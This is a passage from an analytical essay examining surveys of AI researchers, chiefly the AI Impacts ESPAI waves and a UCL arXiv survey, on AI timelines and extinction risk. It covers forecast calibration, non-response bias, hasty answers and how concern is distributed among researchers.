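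The two dates could both be sound if respondents took FAOL to include adoption, despite their instructions. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and respondents in a hurry could easily have read it the same way. Their FAOL answers would then partly be forecasts of how fast employers adopt the technology.

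For a third estimate, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it, then projected the same rate forward. If an area had come a third of the way in ten years, it would have twenty years to go. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This favours the earlier date a little. But the method assumes steady progress and covers one area at a time, whereas HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

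Respondents also differ greatly. AI Impacts wrote that individuals in the 2023 wave "disagreed a lot" about both HLMI and FAOL. When some people name dates within a decade and others name dates in the next century, most will be far off whatever happens. A larger sample doesn't change this. The statistical margin around the 2023 curve was narrower than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues explain that this was only because more people had answered. The margin shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, not how close that opinion is to the truth.

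People can disagree about the best guess and still be well calibrated if each gives a wide enough range. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) found that his readers' ranges were too narrow. He had asked for ranges that would contain the right answer with 90% confidence. On one question, about how well an AI system would do in a programming contest by 2027, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them. This showed that his readers were overconfident years before the answer was known. They aren't a sample of AI researchers, but the same check would work on ESPAI's answers.

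Experienced forecasters have also struggled to predict distant dates. On Metaculus, a website where users build a record of accuracy, the predicted date for one version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after the release of the language model GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, and then fell again in 2022. Alexander found almost no reason for the rise. He also cites an analysis of 1,373 settled yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus users beat a simple statistical rule on both sets, but by less on AI questions (0.88 points against 1.25).

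The extinction question is even harder to test. Its general version has no time limit, so no amount of waiting can show that the event won't happen, and if it does happen, nobody may be left to check the forecasts. The version with a 100-year limit runs until the 2120s. Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores are little evidence that researchers can predict extinction, because whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on what governments, companies and safety researchers do as well as on what the technology can do.

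### What averaging can and cannot fix

The standard reply to complaints about scattered answers is that a group can be more accurate than its members. For dates, this is a matter of arithmetic:

(average date − outcome)² = average of (each date − outcome)² − variance of the dates

Disagreement among respondents is no reason to discard their average forecast. Suppose three researchers predict HLMI in 2035, 2045 and 2070, and it arrives in 2040. Their errors are 5, 5 and 30 years, and the average of the squared errors is about 317. The variance of their answers, which measures their spread around their average of 2050, is about 217. The difference, 100, is the squared error of the average date, which is ten years off. The same arithmetic applies to probabilities and Brier scores, and so to the averaged curves that AI Impacts publishes.

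But the formula guarantees only that the average will do at least as well as a typical member of the group. In the example, two of the three researchers were closer than the average was. If everyone is badly wrong in the same direction, the average is badly wrong too.

To see how much this matters, split each person's error into a part b that everyone shares and an independent part with a typical size of s. For n people, the expected squared error of the average is:

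b² + s²/n

The 2023 survey's average forecast for HLMI came from 1,714 people. If their independent errors were typically 30 years, averaging would reduce the combined effect of those errors to less than one year. But if all the forecasts were also off by 15 years in the same direction, that error would remain in the average, however many people were surveyed.

Respondents clearly share some errors. The choice between asking about fixed years and asking about fixed probabilities alone moved the 2023 survey's date for HLMI by 17 years. Respondents also read the same papers and see the same products. In 2022, most of them failed to foresee what language models were about to do, and averaging their answers preserved the mistake. Combining the answers adds another source of error, because fitting a curve to each response and merging the curves both involve judgment calls (Adamczewski, 2024, *How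 should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

### From near tasks to distant ones

Researchers' answers about tasks a few years away have been of some use. They were weakly related to the order in which events happened, and the specialists in the 2022 tournament clearly beat the public. But ESPAI's dates have been wrong by several years in both directions, and in mathematics perhaps by decades.

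Alexander thinks even forecasts this weak are better than nothing. He argues that people who are told only that nobody knows tend to assume that AI is certainly far off or certainly close. In 2023 he wrote that the surveys and other methods together suggested human-level AI in 10 to 40 years, with a wide margin on either side. He also warned readers not to move the range to correct for whichever bias they suspect.

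The record supports that warning, because the forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Most of the first-wave tasks that had come due by 2022 were late, while most of the visible errors since then have been AI arriving sooner than forecasters expected. The recent errors alone are therefore not a good reason to subtract years from the 2042 date for HLMI. The early arrivals were largely in language and programming, and the late ones included games and folding laundry. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. Researchers could be far too cautious about mathematics and still predict HLMI too early if some kind of physical work turns out to be very hard.

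Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't show who is right about long-term ones. Epoch AI split the AI Digest's forecasters into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group forecast faster progress on benchmarks, but the second was only slightly more accurate, and the difference could have been chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of how close HLMI is.

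The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which will be the first test of the HLMI curve. If HLMI hasn't arrived by then, their Brier score will be 0.01, and anyone who said 1% will score 0.0001. Both are excellent scores, and the difference between them would be almost no help in judging whether 2047, the respondents' 50% date, was a good forecast.

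## Do the answers show what the field believes?

Readers can test the surveys as reports of the field's opinion without waiting for HLMI. The reports are accurate only if respondents hold the views they give and resemble the researchers who didn't reply.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. Grace uses this as evidence that the result wasn't caused by worried researchers being more likely to reply. But it also suggests that many respondents gave a number without having a view.

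### Answers from people without an opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse showed in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) how common such answers can be. Interviewers had asked the same American voters the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

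Changes of mind could explain some of this, but they should make answers four years apart agree less than answers two years apart. On one question, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers agreed about as well after four years as after two. Converse concluded that a small minority had firm views on this question and that most of the others answered as if at random, even though the interviewers had let them say they had no opinion. Political scientists came to call such answers non-attitudes.

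Christopher Achen disputed this conclusion in 1975, arguing that people with real views can still give unstable answers when questions are vague. The same argument could apply to the extinction question, because respondents have to decide for themselves what counts as "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman gave a different explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that most people have no ready-made answer to a policy question, but have many considerations that often conflict. The question and whatever they have recently heard or thought about bring a few of these to mind, and their answer is roughly the average of those few. In a 1987 study, interviewers asked people what they had been thinking about as they answered. Many mentioned considerations on both sides, and these people were more likely to change their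 answers when asked the same questions again some weeks later.

A researcher who has never thought about the extinction question might reach it near the end of the survey and type "5%" within a few seconds. If this is a non-attitude, the researcher picked 5% only because it looked like a sensible small number. The same person might type 1% or 20% a month later, and the first answer wouldn't help predict the second. The average of a thousand such answers would show how people choose numbers rather than what they believe about AI.

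On Zaller and Feldman's account, the researcher based the 5% on whatever came to mind at that moment, perhaps an alarming article and a model that had failed at a simple task that morning. The same researcher might answer 15% after a month of impressive product launches. But a colleague more inclined to worry would usually give higher answers, so each answer carries some information about the person. The average would then reflect the mix of hopes and fears circulating in the field, and also what the questionnaire had just brought to mind.

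AI Impacts' data could test this last point. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the questionnaire mentioned extinction. If people answer from whatever comes to mind, these respondents should give somewhat different answers about the long-run effects of HLMI from respondents who had not just rated such risks. The anonymised data are public, so anyone could make the comparison.

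### What asking twice would reveal

A more direct test would be to ask the same people the same question a few weeks apart. If each answer consists of a stable leaning plus noise, the correlation between the two rounds is:

correlation = variance of leanings / (variance of leanings + variance of noise)

A correlation near zero would mean that the answers reveal almost nothing about the individuals who gave them. A middling correlation, such as 0.4, is harder to interpret. Everyone might have a leaning and a lot of noise, as Zaller and Feldman would expect, or 40% of people might have firm views while the other 60% answer at random, as Converse would expect.

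Seeing how each person's answer changed would help to distinguish Converse's explanation from Zaller and Feldman's. If Converse's explanation held, four people in ten would repeat their answer almost exactly and the rest would scatter widely. If Zaller and Feldman's held, nearly everyone's answer would change, mostly by moderate amounts. ESPAI can't provide this evidence because it doesn't follow the same people over time.

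### Signs of haste in the 2023 answers

Grace and colleagues estimate that the median respondent took 16 minutes to complete the survey. Most people gave at least 21 numbers: three for each of four tasks, at least three for human-level AI, five for the long-run outcomes of HLMI and one for extinction. They also answered multiple-choice questions, so they spent well under a minute on each answer, including reading the question.

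Most respondents understood the questions about dates well enough to avoid contradicting themselves within a single answer. Of the 2,752 people who answered these questions, 206 said at least once that a milestone was less likely to have happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues discarded these answers, which made up only about 3% of the total.

The answers to two questions show a larger inconsistency. When asked about the long-run effects of HLMI, respondents gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcomes an average probability of 9%. On the general version of the extinction question, the average was 16.2%. If anything, the first figure should be higher, because respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist and "extremely bad" seems to cover other disasters as well as extinction. A different mix of people can't explain the gap, because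 everyone received the first question and a random half received the second.

Some respondents may think that humanity could be permanently disempowered without the outcome being extremely bad, but the format of the questions probably matters too. Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes in the long-run question, which leaves less room for a high number, while they fill in an empty box for the extinction question. Both medians were 5%, so the difference comes mainly from the higher answers, which determine the mean and seem to depend a good deal on how AI Impacts asks the question.

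But random guessing can't explain all the answers. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. Random answers would be very unlikely to differ in the same direction three times. The difference might, however, come from regional habits in answering surveys rather than regional views about AI.

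Respondents also seem to know little about one another's views. Grace and colleagues asked them how much their own expectations for when HLMI would arrive differed from a typical colleague's, and 44% said "not much", while only 10% said "a lot". Given how widely their dates were scattered, many of them must have been mistaken. One would expect this if most people had formed an impression by themselves, rather than in a field that had discussed the question at length.

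The evidence fits Zaller and Feldman's account better than Converse's. Many answers seem to be rough impressions that shift with the format of the question, rather than random numbers or considered beliefs.

### Who is in the sample

Even perfectly considered answers would show only what the respondents think. For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the six publication venues and found email addresses for 92% of them. About 1,600 messages bounced, leaving 18,459 working addresses. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, down from 17% in 2022. The rate fell to 10% in 2024, according to Portfolio, with 2,052 replies before exclusions.

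Such rates are normal for large surveys of specialists. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a rate of 4%. But a normal rate does not make a sample representative, because other surveys may be unrepresentative too.

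To see who was missing in 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They also checked whether the under-represented groups held different opinions:

| Group | How often they replied | How their answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median for extinction 5%, the same as in academia |
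| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average | Those with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction and expected HLMI 11 years sooner than others |

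Correcting these imbalances would not change the results much. Women made up only about a tenth of the researchers, so correcting their share of the sample would change it by about five percentage points at most. Even if women were 20 points less likely than men to put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, the overall share giving that answer would fall by only one point.

Including more researchers from Asia would probably raise the estimates of risk. The adjustment is uncertain, though, because Grace and colleagues compared response rates by researchers' current location and opinions by where they took their first degree, and many researchers with a Chinese or Indian degree work in North America or Europe.

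Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies have been publishing less at the six venues. The survey only invites people who publish there, so a higher response rate wouldn't fix this. It can therefore describe the views of researchers who publish at the main academic venues, but it is a poor guide to the views of the people building the most advanced systems.

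Interviews with AI company employees can't fill the gap. SMARTmania describes a series in which the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on camera. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50% and another at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are over-represented.

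### The dispute over people who didn't reply

Researchers who didn't respond may hold different opinions from those who did, and opinions are harder to look up than gender, citations or employer. A user called lilly raised this concern in January 2024 in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). In lilly's view, many AI researchers aren't very concerned about risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would have given different answers if they had. People who already knew AI Impacts' work might also have been more likely to respond. Leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%, and lilly saw no reason to relax that standard just because surveys of experts usually fall short of it.

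Grace replied that the invitation didn't reveal the topic that specifically. This answers the simplest form of the objection well, since people can't avoid questions about extinction that they don't expect. But the invitation wasn't completely neutral, because it named the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, which the press had covered widely. Grace tried different logos and affiliations in 2022 and saw no systematic effect on response rates, although she says this was not a careful experiment. In 2023, AI Impacts also invited authors from four new venues, who were less likely to have seen the survey before, and their answers were similar to those from the original two venues.

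Self-selection can have a large effect when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll that put an adapted version of the extinction question to the audience at a Harvard event. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The paper gives self-selection as one likely reason, but also points to changes in the wording and answer format, the different population and the two years between the surveys. The comparison can't show how much ESPAI's vague invitation reduced self-selection, but it does show why the organisers kept the invitation vague.

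Grace's second reply is that hardly anyone quit the survey when they reached the questions about risk. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished it. If many researchers disliked such questions enough to avoid the survey, some of those who started it without expecting them should have quit on seeing them. The argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished.

The 95% excludes people who left before answering anything, because they don't count as respondents. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them answered nothing. Those 492 could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If, at worst, all of them would have put the risk below 10%, including them would reduce the share who put it at 10% or more, on the general version of the question, from 47% to 40%. That change would be noticeable but would not overturn the result. The larger uncertainty is about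 the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey.

Grace's third defence is payment. In a pilot for the 2023 wave, researchers offered $50 replied at a substantially higher rate than those offered nothing, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. If more people take part for the money, their opinions should have less effect on who replies. When lilly suggested inviting fewer people and paying each of them $100, Grace answered that she had tried that amount the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". This surprised lilly, who asked whether the drop was statistically significant.

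### How far silence could move the result

None of these replies measures the opinions of people who stayed silent. Simple arithmetic shows how much could depend on them. Let r be the response rate, s the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more, and x the unknown share of non-respondents who would do so. Then:

share among everyone invited = r × s + (1 − r) × x

In 2024, about 10% of the researchers invited to the survey responded, and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If no non-respondents would have given an answer that high, the share among everyone invited would be about 5% (0.1 × 51%). If all of them would have, it would be about 95% (5% + 90%). The survey answers alone can't narrow this range. Anyone who says that half of AI researchers see a risk of at least 10% is assuming that about 51% of non-respondents would have said so too, meaning that whether people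 reply is unrelated to their opinion on this question.

The range is so wide because its width always equals the share of people who didn't reply. Even a survey that met the medical journals' 60% threshold would leave 40 points of uncertainty, with a true share anywhere from 31% to 71%. The worst case is therefore a poor reason to dismiss this survey in particular, since the same reasoning would rule out nearly every survey. But it does show that a large sample alone doesn't narrow the range. If 100,000 people had received invitations and 10,000 had replied, the range would still run from 5% to 95%.

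A more useful question is how strongly opinion would have to affect people's willingness to reply. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the discussion, asked lilly to put a number on the bias. If researchers who see a risk of at least 10% are k times as likely to reply as others, then:

share among everyone invited = s / (s + k × (1 − s))

For the 2024 figure of 51%, this gives:

| Likelihood of replying, compared with less worried researchers | Share of everyone invited who see a risk of at least 10% |
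|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 61% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |

The true share could be as low as 10% only if worried researchers were more than nine times as likely to reply as others. Christiano thought even a factor of two or three was implausible, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of around 1.5 at most, and he expected opinion to have no larger an effect. For the 2023 figures, he thought a reported share of 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

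His estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement. Opinions about AI could affect who replies more than gender or employer does, since people who expect dramatic progress may find the topic more interesting and may also worry more. Even if researchers who see a risk of at least 10% were twice as likely to reply, they would still make up a third of the field. Non-response could easily make "half of AI researchers" wrong, but the bias would have to be extraordinary for such views to be rare.

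### The respondents who had thought little

People concerned about smarter-than-human machines may have raised the median by replying in large numbers. If so, the median should be lower among respondents who had given the subject little thought, since someone who can't remember thinking about such machines is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey out of concern about them. But the median was 5% in both cases.

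Another calculation supports Grace's argument by showing that the median doesn't depend on a committed minority. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal", which the questionnaire explained as "This has been a particular interest of mine". If all of them had answered above the median and were removed, the new median would be the answer originally at about the 45th percentile, which Grace reports was also 5%.

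But answers can differ widely even when the median is 5%. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the general version of the extinction question answered 10% or more, compared with 41% for the version with a 100-year limit, and the median was 5% for both versions. Concerned researchers could have raised the mean and the share answering 10% or more without moving the median. The finding lends little support to the 2024 headline that 51% see a risk of at least 10%, because that figure comes from a different wave and a different summary of the answers.

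People may also skip a survey for reasons unrelated to how much they have thought about its subject. Suppose two researchers have given little thought to the future of AI, one because it seems exciting but remote and the other because it seems silly. If people like the first tend to reply and people like the second don't, respondents who have thought little about the subject will be more worried than the many nonrespondents who have thought just as little. Comparing respondents with one another can't reveal this difference.

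Slight evidence suggests that some people do stay away because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain their decision. Twelve did, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve volunteers out of thousands can't show how common this is. The finding is good evidence against the charge that activists created the 5% median, but it can't rule out that dismissive researchers are missing.

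It also invites the opposite criticism, that respondents gave their answers without much thought. The questionnaire defined "a lot" of thought as "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". Anyone who chose a lower option came close to admitting that they had no view of their own, yet nearly all of them gave a probability. Joshua Blake, another participant in the forum discussion, suspected that many people put 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". If so, people who had thought little about the topic could have the same median as everyone else just because both groups use 5% to mean "unlikely".

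Grace argues that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that if 5% were a confused way of writing a tiny number, the many answers of 10% and 50% would be hard to explain. These points count against the suggestion that respondents had a tiny number in mind, but they don't address the suggestion that respondents had no number in mind.

An answer given without much thought can still be informative, since first impressions and longer reflection seem to lead to roughly similar answers. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9%. Few people choose numbers between 5% and 10%, so just under half of this group probably answered 10% or more, which isn't far from the figures for all respondents. Reflection may even increase concern, although Grace and colleagues warn that people may instead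 think more about the subject because it worries them.

Readers should be careful with one table in the paper. It lists 71% of those who had thought a lot as giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but the same appendix puts the median answer for people who had thought more at 5%. These figures can hardly both be right.

The two criticisms apply to different people. Respondents who had thought little about the subject are unlikely to have joined out of worry, but they are the least likely to have a considered belief. Those who had thought a lot probably have one, but they are the most likely to have joined because they care about the subject. To dismiss the 5% median entirely, a critic therefore needs separate evidence for two claims, which could both be true. One is that the first group's answers mean almost nothing, and the other is that the second group is more worried than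 other researchers who have thought just as much.

Christiano thought respondents' lack of reflection was a much bigger complication than non-response. He concluded that typical machine learning researchers, like most of the public, haven't thought seriously about the effects of AI, but that their intuitive reaction is to find a range of bad outcomes plausible. His description fits the evidence better than saying that AI researchers believe there is a 5% chance of extinction. A researcher who types 5% after a few seconds may believe nothing more precise than that a catastrophe can't be ruled out.

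## How is concern about AI distributed among researchers?

Answers to the extinction question were widely scattered in the 2024 wave, which the median of 10% doesn't show. The median would be the same if everybody answered 10%, or if nearly half answered 1%, nearly half answered 50% and the rest answered 10%. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles, the values that divide respondents into four groups of equal size, as 1%, 10% and 25%. Portfolio's figures for the three wordings combined are consistent with this spread. The mean was 18.2%, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%.

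| Respondents, from least to most worried | Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0 to 1% |
| Second quarter | 1 to 10% |
| Third quarter | 10 to 25% |
| Highest quarter | 25 to 100% |

The mean can be used to estimate roughly how worried the highest quarter was. If everyone in the other three quarters gave the highest answer in their range, they would contribute 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 25 = 9 points to the mean. The highest quarter would have to supply the other 9.2 points, which requires an average answer of about 37%. If everyone else gave the lowest answer in their range, the highest quarter's average would be about 62%. The most worried quarter of researchers therefore put the probability of such a catastrophe between about 37% and 62% on average, while the least worried quarter thought it very unlikely, at 1% or less.

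Hanania argues that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that in this case "the field can't agree on anything". Some of the spread is probably noise from hasty answers. But in the invented example of a hundred hurried researchers who all believed 5%, the lower and upper quartiles were 5% and 10%. The real quartiles differ by a factor of 25, so noise alone could explain them only if it were far larger than in the example. Still, Hanania overstates the disagreement, since 72% of the researchers in the same wave wanted more AI safety research.

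The share of worried researchers also depends on the question. In the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues asked about outcomes as bad as human extinction in different ways, and the share of respondents who gave them at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%.

### Optimists who see a chance of disaster

A researcher can worry about extinction and still think good outcomes from AI are more likely than bad ones. ESPAI asks about five long-run outcomes of HLMI, so each respondent's total probability for good outcomes can be compared with their total for bad ones. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Yet 48% of these "net optimists" gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

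A net optimist might, for example, give a 25% chance to an extremely good outcome, 35% to a good one, 20% to a neutral one, 12% to a bad one and 8% to an extremely bad one. This person gives good outcomes a total of 60% and bad ones 20%, but still sees an 8% chance of something like extinction.

Most respondents who saw at least a 5% chance of disaster from AI still expected it to turn out well on balance. If 68% of respondents were net optimists and 48% of those saw at least a 5% chance of disaster, about 33% of all respondents were both. In total, 58% of respondents saw at least that chance. Newspaper stories that contrast worried researchers with optimistic ones often put people who are both into only one group.

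Bao, Calice and Brossard found the same mixture of views when they surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method to group them by outlook, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 21% were simply positive, and only 10% were sceptical. Members of the public were about half as likely as scientists to see both high risks and high benefits, and more than twice as likely to be sceptical.

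### What researchers rate as most worrying

Researchers rate several other AI scenarios as deserving more concern than extinction over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 83% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI making it easy to spread false information, and 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% chose one of those levels for dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and growing inequality. The figures were 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for AI causing a catastrophe.

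Respondents can rate every scenario as highly as they like, so those who worry about false information may also worry about powerful AI. The shares who are seriously concerned about each, 83% and 46%, add up to 129%, so at least 29% of respondents must be seriously concerned about both.

The thirty-year limit also lowers the ratings for catastrophe. The general version of the extinction question has no time limit, so someone who expects any disaster to come after 2060 can give extinction a 10% chance and still rate it as deserving little concern within that period. False information, by contrast, was already spreading when the researchers answered.

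ESPAI's ratings mix a scenario's likelihood with its severity, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates the two. It reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts judged the probability and severity of harm from 24 risks over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. False information was among the five risks they expected to do the most severe harm within five years, alongside dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power. This suggests that false information tops ESPAI's list partly because researchers think it would be severe, as well as likely.

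Assuming business as usual, experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These figures aren't comparable with ESPAI's answers on extinction, because the study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic even if nobody died. They also imply a surprisingly high combined risk. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap, which lowers the total, but the calculation suggests that the experts judged each risk without checking what their answers implied together.

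### Faster, slower or the same

Researchers are more evenly divided over how fast AI should develop. On the 2024 question about the best worldwide pace, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Only 9% chose "much slower". Either side can claim a 63% majority by including those who chose the current pace.

Researchers who see a serious risk from AI don't always favor slowing it down. While 51% put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, only 34% preferred a slower pace. Even if everyone in the second group was also in the first, at least a third of the researchers who saw such a risk must have preferred the current pace or a faster one, or not have chosen. Fear of falling behind rivals can't explain this, because the question assumed that every project would change speed equally. These researchers may expect AI to save many lives, or doubt that extra time would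 make it safer.

The website Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, the margin of error is nine or ten points in either direction, so the result is compatible with ESPAI's 34%. About 49% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good and 29% expected it to be bad, yet 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk within five years.

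### Asking without a list

In all these surveys, the organisers chose which risks to ask about. O'Donovan and colleagues think this distorts the picture of researchers' concerns. They object that ESPAI treats researchers as having "privileged access to relevant knowledge" and asks them to predict. They say this approach reveals very little about diversity or uncertainty in the field and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

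The objection is weak on diversity, since answers with quartiles of 1% and 25% show plenty of disagreement. It is stronger on uncertainty, because someone who has studied the subject for years and someone who picked a number in five seconds can both answer 10%. ESPAI also lets researchers express concern by rating scenarios, but only those on AI Impacts' list.

O'Donovan and colleagues, who work in science and technology studies at University College London, therefore ran their own survey. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers since 2020 in four AI categories on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. They chose 99,516 of them at random and emailed them in June 2024, sending two reminders and offering no payment. They analysed 4,260 responses. The group was broader than ESPAI's because it included social scientists who study AI and people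 who apply it in other sciences. About three-quarters of respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

The open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into provisional categories. The team revised these categories and coded all the answers by hand, assigning up to three categories to each. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk.

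O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. They conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a "normal technology", whose dangers come from how people use it, rather than as a potential superintelligence.

The figure of 3.4% for existential risk is less striking beside the other categories, which averaged 2.7%. The percentages for all 50 categories add up to about 137% because many answers fell under more than one. Scientific American had earlier described critics' complaint that speculative scenarios draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and threats to privacy. In the open question, only 4.5% named bias and 4.0% named privacy. Anyone who takes 3.4% as proof that researchers care little about extinction would have to conclude nearly the same about bias and privacy.

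The total also depends on how the coders divided the answers into categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. One answer under "safety" was a warning that AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was approaching before people were ready for it. Another, under "disempowerment", was about humans gradually losing power to more capable machines, which is close to what respondents were asked about in ESPAI. Together with existential risk, these categories come to 12%. Some answers may count under two of them, so the share of people who mentioned any of these worries lies between 4% and 12%. Even 12% is a small minority, but it is more than three times the figure in the headlines.

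The conclusion about normal technology doesn't follow from the answers to the open-ended question, and another result from O'Donovan and colleagues' survey counts against it. 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so some may have been thinking of a modest system. Still, people who expect machines with general intelligence and worry mainly about fake news don't necessarily see AI as a normal technology.

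Respondents who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't) and less likely to name hype (2%, compared with 10%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Here too, the people who take the most extreme risks seriously overlap with those who are enthusiastic about AI.

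### The dispute over methods

Grace wrote in the AI Impacts FAQ, which appeared before the 2026 paper, that the survey was worse than ESPAI in most relevant ways, although it had about 50% more respondents than ESPAI's 2023 wave. Its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for that wave, and it appeared to report no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. She also objected that its authors hadn't chosen the population transparently and had apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys.

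O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. Only 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and the final analysis included 4,260 (4.3%). A fair comparison with ESPAI has to use the same stage for both surveys. The 2024 wave of ESPAI analysed 1,580 responses from 19,874 invitations, or 8%, so its rate of analysed responses was about twice as high rather than almost four times.

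In their 2026 paper, O'Donovan and colleagues answer some of Grace's other points. They explain how they built their list and that they analysed only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked "yes" on the consent form, which may account for the excluded fifth. Her point about non-response still stands. They accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply, but they don't compare respondents with non-respondents. The survey was also available only in English.

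If researchers whose main worry is existential risk were only a third as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be just under 10% (0.034 / (0.034 + 0.966/3)), nearly three times the survey's 3.4%. Even then, extinction would be the main worry of few researchers.

### One researcher, several answers

Suppose a researcher is almost certain that fake videos will distort elections in the next five years. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity or take control from it, but she expects that danger, if it comes, to arrive after 2060. Her answers might look like this:

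| Form of question | Her answer | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, with no time limit | 10% | How likely she thinks the event is, as the question defines it |
| Rating for the next thirty years | "Extreme" concern for false information, "a little" for powerful AI with badly set goals | Likelihood, severity and nearness, mixed together |
| Open question about her main worry | Fake videos before elections | What is uppermost in her mind |
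| Interview | AI still lacks some important abilities, but she would worry more if it began to do research by itself | Her reasons, and what would change her mind |

Her answers don't contradict each other. She would be among the 51% in ESPAI who see a risk of at least 10%, and among those in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey who worry most about misinformation.

O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers only about six months before the 2024 wave of ESPAI. If the two surveys describe the same field, 51% of researchers see a risk of at least 10%, but at most 12% name extinction, loss of control or something similar as their main worry. At least three-quarters of those who see such a risk would then worry most about something else.

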